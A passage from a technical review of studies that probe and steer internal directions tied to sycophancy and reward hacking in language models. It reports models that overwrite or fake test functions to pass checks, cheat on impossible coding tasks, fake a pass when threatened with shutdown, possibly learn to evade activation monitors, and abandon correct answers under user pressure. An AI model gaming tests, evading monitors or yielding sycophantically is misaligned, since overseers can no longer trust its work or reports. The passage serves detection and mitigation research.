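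The selective effect of steering also fits this account. Adding the vector (0.71, −0.71) pushes the model towards agreement and away from correctness. Both changes favour repeating a false claim, but they work against each other when the user's claim is true, so genuine agreement barely changes.

A direction for sycophantic agreement exists on either account, but on this one it combines agreement and falsehood, so it would be less useful where the model can't tell what is true. Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are consistent with this. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not filter out TruthfulQA questions the model couldn't answer, and Qwen3-30B agreed with false suggestions 49.8% of the time. Strong steering lowered this to 45.3% in one direction and raised it to 52.7% in the other. The more varied wording of the questions could also explain the weaker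 effect.

### Reading and steering in different places

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that answer correctly and then switch to a wrong answer after the user objects. In Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, they trained linear probes on the residual stream, the feed-forward blocks and the attention heads, which move information between tokens. In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3% in the feed-forward blocks. Only a few heads in the middle layers gave high accuracy.

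They then steered along each probe's weights. The table shows how often an initially correct answer became wrong after the challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3 (%) | Llama-3.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction, feed-forward blocks | 43.9 | 44.4 |
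| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

Sycophancy was easy to detect in the residual stream, but steering there did no better in Llama than adding a random direction to the attention heads, and it had no effect in Gemma. The heads that best predicted sycophancy attended mainly to the user's objection and the apology that followed, which may be why changing those heads had more effect than steering the residual stream.

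The evidence for the heads is much stronger in Llama than in Gemma. The percentages imply a test set of 164 questions, on which steering the heads reduced Llama's switches from 44 to 21 but Gemma's only from 35 to 31. Gemma's accuracy after the challenge still rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, mostly because it corrected more of its initially wrong answers (about 29, up from 19), which is useful but different from resisting pressure.

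The 99.6% may also overstate how well a probe can detect the decision to give in. The sycophantic examples contain replies such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!", so a probe could score well by recognising an apology. Steering did not remove the apologies. In one example, the steered Gemma apologised for its answer about dinosaurs and then repeated it.

Contrast pairs that include phrases of agreement or disagreement can still produce a good steering vector. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* compared three difference-in-means vectors for giving in to a challenge. The vector from pairs with such a phrase added was the most effective and kept the text most coherent.

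### A validation protocol for steering claims

A stricter test is to read the activation before the model has written its second answer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, did this in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They fixed the criteria for success in advance, and their protocol has seven steps:

1. **Collect both outcomes.** The model answers trivia questions and then faces four kinds of objection: plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal and an appeal to what others think. A judge model labels each initially correct answer as a *flip* if the model switches to a wrong answer and a *hold* if it keeps the right one. Cases where it withdraws its answer without giving another are left out.
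2. **Compare within questions.** For each question with at least one flip and one hold, subtract the average hold activation from the average flip activation, then average these differences over questions. Otherwise, the direction might only separate hard questions from easy ones.
3. **Hold out whole questions.** Build the direction without one question, score that question's cases, and repeat for every question. Holding out single cases would be too lenient, because cases from the same question share most of their text.
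4. **Shuffle the labels.** Swap flips and holds at random within each question and repeat the procedure 20 times. This shows what AUC meaningless labels produce.
5. **Run a positive control.** Use the same procedure to find a direction that should exist, here the one separating prompts with an objection from prompts without one.
6. **Apply the pass mark.** The AUC must reach 0.70 and exceed the average from shuffled labels by two standard deviations.
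7. **Intervene only after a pass.** Remove the direction and measure flips on questions that played no part in finding it.

Neither model passed. The best layer in Qwen had an AUC of 0.582, just above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.574. The best layer in Llama had an AUC of 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. The positive control scored 1.000 in both models.

Step 3 made the largest difference. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the direction had an AUC of 0.814 on the cases used to build it but 0.53 on held-out questions, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Reporting only the first figure would have made the direction seem predictive.

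The positive control scored perfectly, but this shows only that the code works. An objection makes the prompt longer and adds obvious words, so detecting it doesn't show that the procedure could find a subtle signal. The shuffled labels are better evidence on this point, since Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that a direction with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have stood out clearly from them. The result therefore rules out a strong direction at this position in these two models, but there could still be a weaker one, a subspace, or a direction elsewhere in the network.

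### A direction in some larger models

The same researchers tested eight models in November for *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026). They used 568 questions and five wordings of each kind of objection. In three models, they also removed the capitulation direction at every layer and measured the change in flips.

| Model | AUC | Shuffled-label threshold | Change in flips (points, 95% interval) |
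|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |

Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed. Removing the direction from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cut flips by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Removing it from Llama-3.1 8B had no detectable effect, although that model had also passed.

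Aamir and Bin Adil infer that the better a direction detects the behaviour, the more likely it is to affect the behaviour. That is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the interval for the 1.5-billion-parameter model includes an effect as large as the successful one. They postponed a planned test of the 14-billion-parameter model because of cost.

The AUCs may partly measure which kind of objection the user made. Flips and holds on the same question always follow different kinds of objection, and some kinds work better than others. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model flipped under plain doubt but not under an emotional appeal on 49 questions, and did the reverse on 15. A direction that encoded plain doubt would therefore partly predict flips. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the link between objection and outcome. Aamir and Bin Adil found that 57% of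 the attention heads in that model's first layer exceeded their shuffled-label thresholds, which suggests this problem is present because the first layer has done too little processing to represent a decision to give in.

They also scanned every attention head and found no sign of a strong signal beyond what they had found in the residual stream. Heads were most predictive in the same models where the residual stream was most predictive. This doesn't refute Genadi and colleagues' steering result, because the scan tested only prediction, and it used the activation before the reply rather than during it.

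### Different pressures and different pathways

A single model may arrive at sycophantic answers in different ways depending on the situation. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) wrote system prompts for three personas: one gives in to preserve harmony, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. They ran Gemma-2-9B with each persona, and with a neutral one, on 948 situations covering eight kinds of social pressure.

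From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe identified the persona with 100% accuracy. A judge model that saw only the responses chose the correct one of five conditions 57.8% of the time. Subtracting the neutral persona's activation showed that all three personas moved the model along a common axis, which accounted for about 40% of the variance in these shifts. A single sycophancy direction would mostly capture this axis and miss the differences among the three personas.

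Flattery mainly shifted activations along the approval-seeking directions, while pressure to agree with a group shifted them along the other two sets of directions. The attention heads associated with the harmony-seeking persona were most active in emotional personal situations, but the persona's residual-stream directions mattered most under group pressure. A direction found with one kind of pressure might therefore miss sycophancy caused by another.

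The personas make these results hard to interpret. Their prompts describe how to behave, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt, and the common axis might represent an instruction to give way. Jain and colleagues checked this with 80 situations that had no persona. A new probe still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, but it may have recognised the type of situation, since each mode had its own, such as a vulnerable friend or a possible promotion. The directions found with and without personas had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12. A probe trained on the personas identified the mode in the new situations 58.3% of the time at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, where chance is 33.3%. It reached these accuracies only after a correction for the overall shift that the persona prompts caused.

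By contrast, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) built sycophancy directions from two sets of multiple-choice questions and found cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96 between them in every model checkpoint. So a direction can be stable across datasets that test sycophancy in the same way, but change almost completely when the situation changes.

Adding a persona's directions to a neutral run also worked better than removing them from a persona's run. Adding eight directions reproduced 98% of the average shift for the approval-seeking persona, but removing 32 had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence of redundancy. But they removed the directions only at the last token in one layer, so information about the persona could still have reached later layers from the rest of the prompt.

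### Why the reward-model result looks different

Fein and colleagues found that a classifier could barely separate helpful from harmful agreement in most reward models, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues separated genuine from sycophantic agreement almost perfectly. Model size does not explain the difference, because Vennemeyer and colleagues' results held in a 4-billion-parameter model and in Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which Skywork-Llama-8B is based.

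The choice of layer may explain part of it. Fein and colleagues read only the last layer, and in Qwen3-30B the two agreement directions moved somewhat closer together again after layer 30. But in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the last 16 layers still distinguished the two kinds of agreement about 93% of the time, compared with 53% in early layers. So the two kinds can remain distinguishable in late layers, at least in a model that has not gone through reward training.

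The evidence suggests that the results differ because the studies used different contrasts and asked different questions. Fein and colleagues' nulling direction captured agreement in general, which is (1, 0) in the two-coordinate example. Nulling it would therefore affect both kinds of agreement in any of these models.

Fein and colleagues' classifier did compare warranted and unwarranted agreement directly, so its failure needs another explanation. Vennemeyer and colleagues used simple facts that the model reliably knew, while Fein and colleagues chose benchmarks that reward models had not mastered. A classifier can't separate the two kinds of agreement if the activation doesn't show whether the answer is right. The reward models' scores did reflect some of this information when comparing answers to the same question. On questions it could answer unaided, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the user's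 suggestion 95.9% of the time when it was right and 23.7% when it was wrong. This fits the earlier suggestion that the classifier was limited by receiving only one response at a time. Papadatos and Freedman succeeded with a probe in a middle layer of a reward model, using labels for unwarranted agreement, which also suggests that the contrast used in training matters, and perhaps the layer.

Results for the generating models also conflict partly because the studies use different standards of success. Recognising an apology with a probe, finding a direction that predicts when a model will flip its answer, and preventing the flip with an intervention are different results. Aamir and Bin Adil found both a direction that predicted flips and an intervention that prevented them only in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

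### What carries over to reward models

The results on capitulation are of little use for understanding reward models, which don't choose whether to change an answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment is more relevant because the network processes a finished response and the activation is taken from the end of that response, as in a reward model. A reward model built on the same language model may well inherit the distinction between the two kinds of agreement in its middle layers, but its score does not necessarily depend on that distinction.

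We can't tell from a policy's sycophancy how its reward model represents agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the condition under which training makes a policy more sycophantic. That condition depends on how the learned reward scores agreement and correction, and many different internal representations could produce the same scores.

A direction specific to sycophantic agreement could also be the wrong one to null. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 for agreement and 1 for correctness, so that its head is (0.5, 1) in the two-coordinate example. It correctly scores correct disagreement (1) above sycophantic agreement (0.5). Nulling the sycophancy direction, (0.71, −0.71), changes the head to (0.75, 0.75), so both responses score 0.75 and the reward model can no longer distinguish them. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the projection, as Papadatos and Freedman did with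 their probe, would instead widen the gap in favour of the correct answer.

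## Directions in models that learn to cheat on tasks

Several researchers have found a direction in coding models trained with rewards from automated tests along which activations rise when the model cheats. Some have reduced cheating by intervening on that direction. Few of these researchers checked whether an unrelated direction, or simply inspecting the output, would have worked as well.

### A shortcut direction from sentences without code

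In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (also circulated as *From Rebound to Remedy*), Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

Both models went through three phases. In the first ten or so training steps, they often replaced the tests with new ones that their own solutions failed. They then tried to solve the problems, most of which were too hard for them. After about step 25, they went back to overwriting the tests, now with functions that only printed a message such as "All tests passed". When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, the models returned to cheating sooner, so the return seems to depend on how scarce reward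 for honest solutions is.

To look for cheating in the activations, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations other than coding. In one pair, where a metric counts closed support tickets, one speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything and the other plans to fix the underlying problem. They used 60 pairs to compute a "shortcut" direction, the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of sentence. They built directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated in the same way. All three directions ranked all 20 held-out pairs correctly, but only the shortcut direction closely followed the rise in cheating during training. Perfect accuracy on held-out sentences is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction will track a behaviour.

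On the coding responses, projection on the shortcut direction separated cheating from everything else with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and coding style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. This is good evidence that the result doesn't come from length or style, and that an arbitrary direction wouldn't work as well. The shortcut direction also transferred unusually far, from sentences about support tickets to code that overwrites a test.

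Directions rebuilt from the same sentences after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, whether or not the model had learned to cheat. A developer could therefore build the direction once, before training starts. The high similarity also suggests that training hardly changed how the models represent shortcuts in these sentences. Training did change how far the models' own responses extended along the direction.

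The AUC has two weaknesses. First, it seems to pool responses from the whole training run. Most of the successful cheating came late in the run, so other changes in the responses over time could add to the separation. Comparing responses to the same problem at the same training step would avoid this. Second, the cheating responses contain a rewritten test function, which a text search could find.

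### The direction as a training penalty

Wu and Tang then used the direction to discourage cheating. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt (16 here) and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group average. If s is a response's projection on the shortcut direction, they compute

z = (s − group average of s) / max(group standard deviation of s, 0.1)

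and reduce the reward r of every response with a positive z in one of two ways:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r × (1 − α / (1 + e^−z))

The experiments can't have computed s as the paper's method section describes, from the activation at the prompt's last token. In these models an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so all 16 responses to a prompt share the activation at the end of that prompt. Every s would equal the group average, every z would be zero, and neither penalty would change anything. The paper reports large effects, so the score presumably came from activations in the responses. An activation taken late in a response can reflect a finished cheat as well as an inclination to cheat.

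The table shows how often each model, after training, cheated when it could overwrite the tests, and what share of problems it solved when it could not.

| Intervention during training | Phi-4-mini cheats (%) | Phi-4-mini solves (%) | Llama-3.2 cheats (%) | Llama-3.2 solves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Direction removed while generating | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
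| Additive penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

The multiplicative penalty cut cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. It also preserved most of what the models would have learned by training without access to the tests, which led them to solve 15.2% and 6.8% of tasks.

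Wu and Tang attribute the advantage of the multiplicative form to its concentration on high-reward responses. The size of α probably matters as well. Suppose a successful cheat has a reward of 3.5 and a z of 1, while an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5:

| Penalty | Cheat's reward at α = 1 | Cheat's reward at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Multiplicative | 0.94 | −1.62 |

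Only the multiplicative penalty at α = 2 makes this cheat worth less than an honest failure. That fits the results for Phi-4-mini, whose cheating rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. However, because z is relative to the group, some cheats always escape the penalty. In a group made up entirely of cheats, roughly half fall below the average and keep their full reward.

A good result from a penalty does not require a good detector. Ariahw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B in a similar environment, where it cheated 79% of the time without intervention. They compared penalties based on several detectors, with three training runs for each:

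- A linear probe classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training, but its penalty reduced cheating to 0%.
- The true labels with 10% of them deliberately flipped left an average of 15% cheating, because one of the three runs learned to cheat.
- A judge model that was right only about half the time still gave some protection, but the policy learned less about coding.

The probe therefore did better than a more accurate detector. Ariahw and colleagues suggest the probe might respond to precursors of cheating. Another possibility is that its mistakes were mostly false alarms, which slow learning but don't let cheats through.

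In runs where the policy learned to cheat despite a detector, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training, possibly because the policies were learning to evade detection. In one such run with a probe, later responses contained more superfluous comments and more misleading explanations of the code. There were too few runs to determine whether the policies were learning evasion.

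### Separating hacking from declining to hack

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, in longer tasks. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass them only by cheating. Their 103 transcripts included tool calls and had up to 120 turns and roughly 80,000 tokens each. The model cheated successfully in 42 of them.

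A judge model labelled passages about a sentence long in which the model moved towards a hack, and others in which it declined to hack, for example by accepting that a test would fail. Meek and colleagues took 24 of the hacked transcripts and built the direction in three steps:

1. Within each transcript, subtract the average activation of all other passages from that of the hacking passages. Average these differences over transcripts and scale the result to length 1.
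2. Do the same for the declining passages.
3. Subtract the declining vector from the hacking vector and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.

The hacking and declining vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35. If both are scaled to length 1, 67.5% of each one's squared length lies along their sum and 32.5% along their difference. A direction built by comparing hacking passages with everything else would therefore consist mainly of what hacking and declining to hack have in common. Meek and colleagues suggest that this common part reflects that the model is about to make a decision, since both kinds of passage tend to come late in its reasoning, shortly before it acts.

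Taking the difference removed that shared part, but some of the timing signal remained. Another direction, built from ordinary reasoning by comparing tokens close to the next tool call with tokens far from it, had a cosine of −0.24 with u. The cosine was negative because passages where the model declines to cheat are more closely tied to ending the task. Pushing the model away from hacking therefore also pushes it somewhat towards submitting what it has. On an impossible task, giving up sooner would reduce cheating even if the model's attitude to cheating stayed the same.

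### Capping the projection

Meek and colleagues found that the highest projection on u over the last tokens before a tool call predicted a cheating edit better than the average projection did. Short spikes of this kind would fit the conjecture that a single switch starts a hack, though they would also fit a model that briefly considers several options. The finding led them to use *capping*, which lowers a projection only when it exceeds a threshold τ:

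h′ = h − max(0, u · h − τ) u

They applied it at layer 35 to every reasoning token. The table compares it with two other interventions on three tokens.

| Projection before | Capped at −8 | Reduced by 8 | Nulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −12 | −20 | 0 |
| −6 | −8 | −14 | 0 |
| 3 | −8 | −5 | 0 |

Capping does not change the first token and changes the third token the most. Nulling would move the first two tokens towards hacking, since zero has no special meaning on this scale.

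They tested the interventions on 30 tasks that they had not used to build the directions, with two attempts at each. They also gave the model the original, solvable versions of the tasks to check its ability.

| Intervention | Cheated (%) | Submitted honestly (%) | Solved original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cap at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
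| Reduce projection by 4 | 2 | 88 | 70 |
| Add an optimised vector | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Written instruction only | 2 | 78 | 77 |

Each row covers 60 attempts, so 27% is 16 cheats, 3% is two and 2% is one. The fall from 16 to two is large, but the remaining counts are too small to rank the methods that nearly eliminated cheating. In theory, capping should do less harm than reducing every projection by the same amount, but the difference in solved tasks is too small to confirm this. The steady solve rate shows that capping left the model's coding ability mostly intact, though the model may have given up sooner on the impossible versions.

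Meek and colleagues found the optimised vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging. They adjusted each vector until sentences such as "I should not hack the tests" became more likely and the model's own hacking sentences became less likely. They then looked up the words most associated with each vector. For u, these included "trick" and "disguised", and for its opposite, the Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct". The optimised vectors gave mostly numbers and fragments, so a vector can evidently stop a model from cheating even when the words associated with it don't describe cheating.

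The written instruction was a page of principles against gaming tests, and it worked about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that instructions are more fragile than steering. Most of the instruction's benefit disappeared when they added a sentence to the task in which the task's supposed owner told the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. They didn't test steered models with the same sentence, so the result shows that the instruction is fragile but not that steering is more robust.

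The direction also had some effect outside coding. On natural-language questions from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset about exploiting simple grading rules, steering the model away from hacking lowered the hack rate from 42% to 28% and raised the rate of honest, complete answers from 54% to 72%. This took a much stronger push than in coding, and the strength was chosen using separate questions from the dataset.

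In another test, the model wrote short stories in which a character would lose something by answering a question honestly. Averaged over six stories, the character lied 33% of the time without steering, 56% with the strongest steering towards hacking and 27% with the strongest steering away from it. The increase is clear, but the decrease is only eight stories out of 120. The direction may therefore represent trickery more generally, as the words associated with it also suggest.

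Meek and colleagues list using only one direction as a limitation, since a subspace might capture more of the behaviour. Their results also don't single out u as the hacking direction, because the optimised vector worked at least as well, and a vector built from passages in which the model cited the written principles worked roughly as well. They didn't test a random or unrelated vector.

### Steering on the prompt

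*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, also used ImpossibleBench but found a much higher cost. It subtracted a cheating direction at several layers, either only while the model read the prompt or throughout. The percentages correspond roughly to these counts out of 103 tasks:

| Steering | Cheats | Legitimate solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 24 |
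| Prompt only | 4 | 13 |
| Prompt and response | 1 | 14 |

Steering on the prompt halved cheating, but it nearly halved legitimate solutions too, so the model may just have become worse at getting code to pass tests. Steering throughout reduced cheating by more than it reduced solutions, which is better evidence of a selective effect, though there were only eight cheats before steering. On the tasks where cheating was most common, steering on the prompt alone did better instead, removing all cheating while steering throughout left 6.3%, but differences this small are probably noise.

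The thesis infers that whether a model cheats is largely determined while it processes the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* gives this some support. It reports that a training penalty on changes in how the policy predicts the prompt's tokens kept hack rates under 3% on tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Steering on the prompt also gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than steering on the response.

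All attempts at the same prompt share the prompt's activations, so a monitor can't use them to predict which attempts will involve cheating. Changing those activations can still reduce the chance of cheating in each attempt.

### Combining latents with a classifier

A classifier can combine many SAE latents into a single direction. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained SAEs with about 8,000 latents on the last four layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each token, they rescaled the latents, kept the combinations that varied most, and used logistic regression to estimate the probability of hacking. They then averaged the estimates over tokens and layers. Every step after the SAE is linear, so the classifier at each layer uses one direction in the space of latents.

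The researchers fine-tuned versions of each model on School of Reward Hacks, on ordinary instructions, or on a mixture of both. They trained the classifier only on the two unmixed versions. On the mixed versions, its classifications matched GPT-4o's judgements of the answers with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the answers were hacks. If 82% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.90. The classifier also learned to tell two fine-tuned models apart, so it may detect the effects of the fine-tuning even in honest answers. A better test would compare hacked and honest answers from the same model.

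Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied this kind of monitor to models acting step by step in a text-based game of household tasks. The game offered ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. Higher hacking scores did not always mean more cheating. In Qwen, the version trained entirely on hacks had the highest average score, but the version trained on half hacks chose cheating actions most often.

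The score predicted explicit cheats in the next action with an AUC of 0.77, but bad actions of any kind with an AUC of only 0.57. Flagging the riskiest fifth of steps would catch 68% of explicit cheats, but because these followed only about 2.5% of steps, only about one flagged step in twelve would precede one. Adding facts about the situation and the model's uncertainty about its next token raised the AUC for bad actions to 0.67 but slightly lowered it for explicit cheats.

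### When a text match does as well

A monitor inside the model is useful only if it detects something that the output doesn't already show. An informal experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, shows how easily a probe can fail to do this. The model trained on arithmetic problems with a checker that also accepted a particular wrong answer, which the prompt presented as an earlier attempt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the wrong answer every time.

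A linear probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.54 for shuffled labels. But checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt separated them perfectly. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because the accepted wrong answers tended to be larger. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was 0.565.

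The experimenter then tried to produce a better-hidden cheat by requiring written steps, but the model solved the problems without cheating. A cheat that needs a probe to detect it may therefore be hard to create in small experiments like this one, which limits what they can show about probes.

The cheats in Wu and Tang's study are also visible in the text, so their AUC of 0.97 does not show that a monitor needs activations. Their result is still more informative than the arithmetic probe's, because they derived their direction from unrelated sentences, without examples of cheating code. Meek and colleagues' transcripts are a more promising setting for an internal monitor, since the projection can rise before the model writes the cheating edit.

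### Vampires, werewolves and reward hacking

Even a real reduction in cheating may have little to do with what a direction represents. In another informal experiment, the experimenter adapted Ariahw and colleagues' environment and used a hacking direction to sort responses during training. Updates from suspected cheats went into a separate set of weights, which the experimenter deleted before testing the model. The experimenter also built a control direction from texts about vampires and texts about werewolves.

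| Direction used for sorting | Cheating after training (%) |
|---|---|
| No sorting | 32.3 |
| Random | 9.4 |
| Hacking or honest solution | 0 |
| Vampires or werewolves | 0 |

The irrelevant direction worked as well as the real one because of a flaw in the setup. The experimenter had inserted cheating responses from another source to speed up training, while the honest responses came from the model itself. The two groups differed in many ways besides cheating, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them.

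The experimenter then tested the directions as classifiers on responses that all came from the model, using a version of F1 that gives extra weight to avoiding false alarms. In the residual stream, a direction from handwritten pairs of coding solutions scored 0.37 and the vampire direction 0.26. A direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69, so the activations contained more information about cheating than the handwritten pairs captured.

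This result seems at odds with Wu and Tang's AUC of 0.97, which also came from handwritten pairs. But the two experiments used different models and measures, and the informal one used a model that had only just begun to cheat. Early in training, cheats are rare and varied, which makes them harder to classify, but this is also when a developer would most want to detect them.

### A predictive direction that did not control cheating

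A third informal study, on Gemma 2 2B, tested whether suppressing a direction that predicts cheating would stop the model from cheating. In the scenario, the model had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again, but it could fake a pass, for example by changing a setting. The experimenter trained a classifier on activations from cheating and honest responses, then subtracted the classifier's direction from the activations at every token while the model generated new responses.

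Averaged over three conditions, one judge model's labels showed no change in cheating, while the other's showed a drop of nine percentage points, almost all of it from one condition. The two sets of labels agreed only moderately, and each condition had only 30 to 50 responses, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The experimenter could steer the model's cheating with a different direction, a difference-in-means direction built from stories about AI agents acting with or without permission. In one version of the scenario, steering one way along this direction lowered cheating from 65% to 20%, and steering the other way raised it to 72%. The failure of the classifier's direction therefore fits the earlier finding that the best direction for detecting a behaviour can be a poor one for changing it.

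The same study also trained probes on the prompt. Their AUCs for predicting cheating were 0.80 to 0.90 when training and test examples came from the same conditions, but fell to about 0.5 when whole conditions were held out. The probes had mostly learned to identify the condition each example came from. Aamir and Bin Adil's protocol for sycophancy holds out whole questions to catch this kind of error.

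### Which positive results have comparable controls

The table shows how far the main positive results include similar checks.

| Study | Unrelated direction used for reading | Unrelated direction used for intervention | Alternative that needs no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tang | Yes, AUC of 0.51–0.57 against 0.97 | No | Judge model, somewhat less effective |
| Ariahw and colleagues | No | No, but they tried true labels with random errors | Judge model, less effective |
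| Meek and colleagues | No | No | Written instruction, about as effective |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | No | They did not intervene | None, since GPT-4o supplied the reference labels |

Wu and Tang's result from reading activations has the best controls, and none of the intervention experiments used a placebo direction for comparison. Meek and colleagues' experiment with stories partly makes up for this, because pushing activations in opposite directions had opposite effects on lying, which general damage to the model would not explain. But they measured this in fiction, not in the coding tasks where capping worked.

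If Wu and Tang's penalty used a placebo, a direction unrelated to cheating, about half of all responses would get a positive z, whether they cheated or not. If z has a bell-shaped distribution, the multiplicative penalty at α = 2 would cut every kind of reward to about a third on average. A successful cheat would still earn about 1.1 points and an honest failure about 0.2, so cheating would remain the better strategy. The shortcut direction's ability to recognise cheats therefore probably contributed to the result. The added noise could still delay the discovery of cheating beyond the 200 steps of training, and measuring how much of the reduction comes from this delay would require a run with a placebo direction, such as the one for formality.
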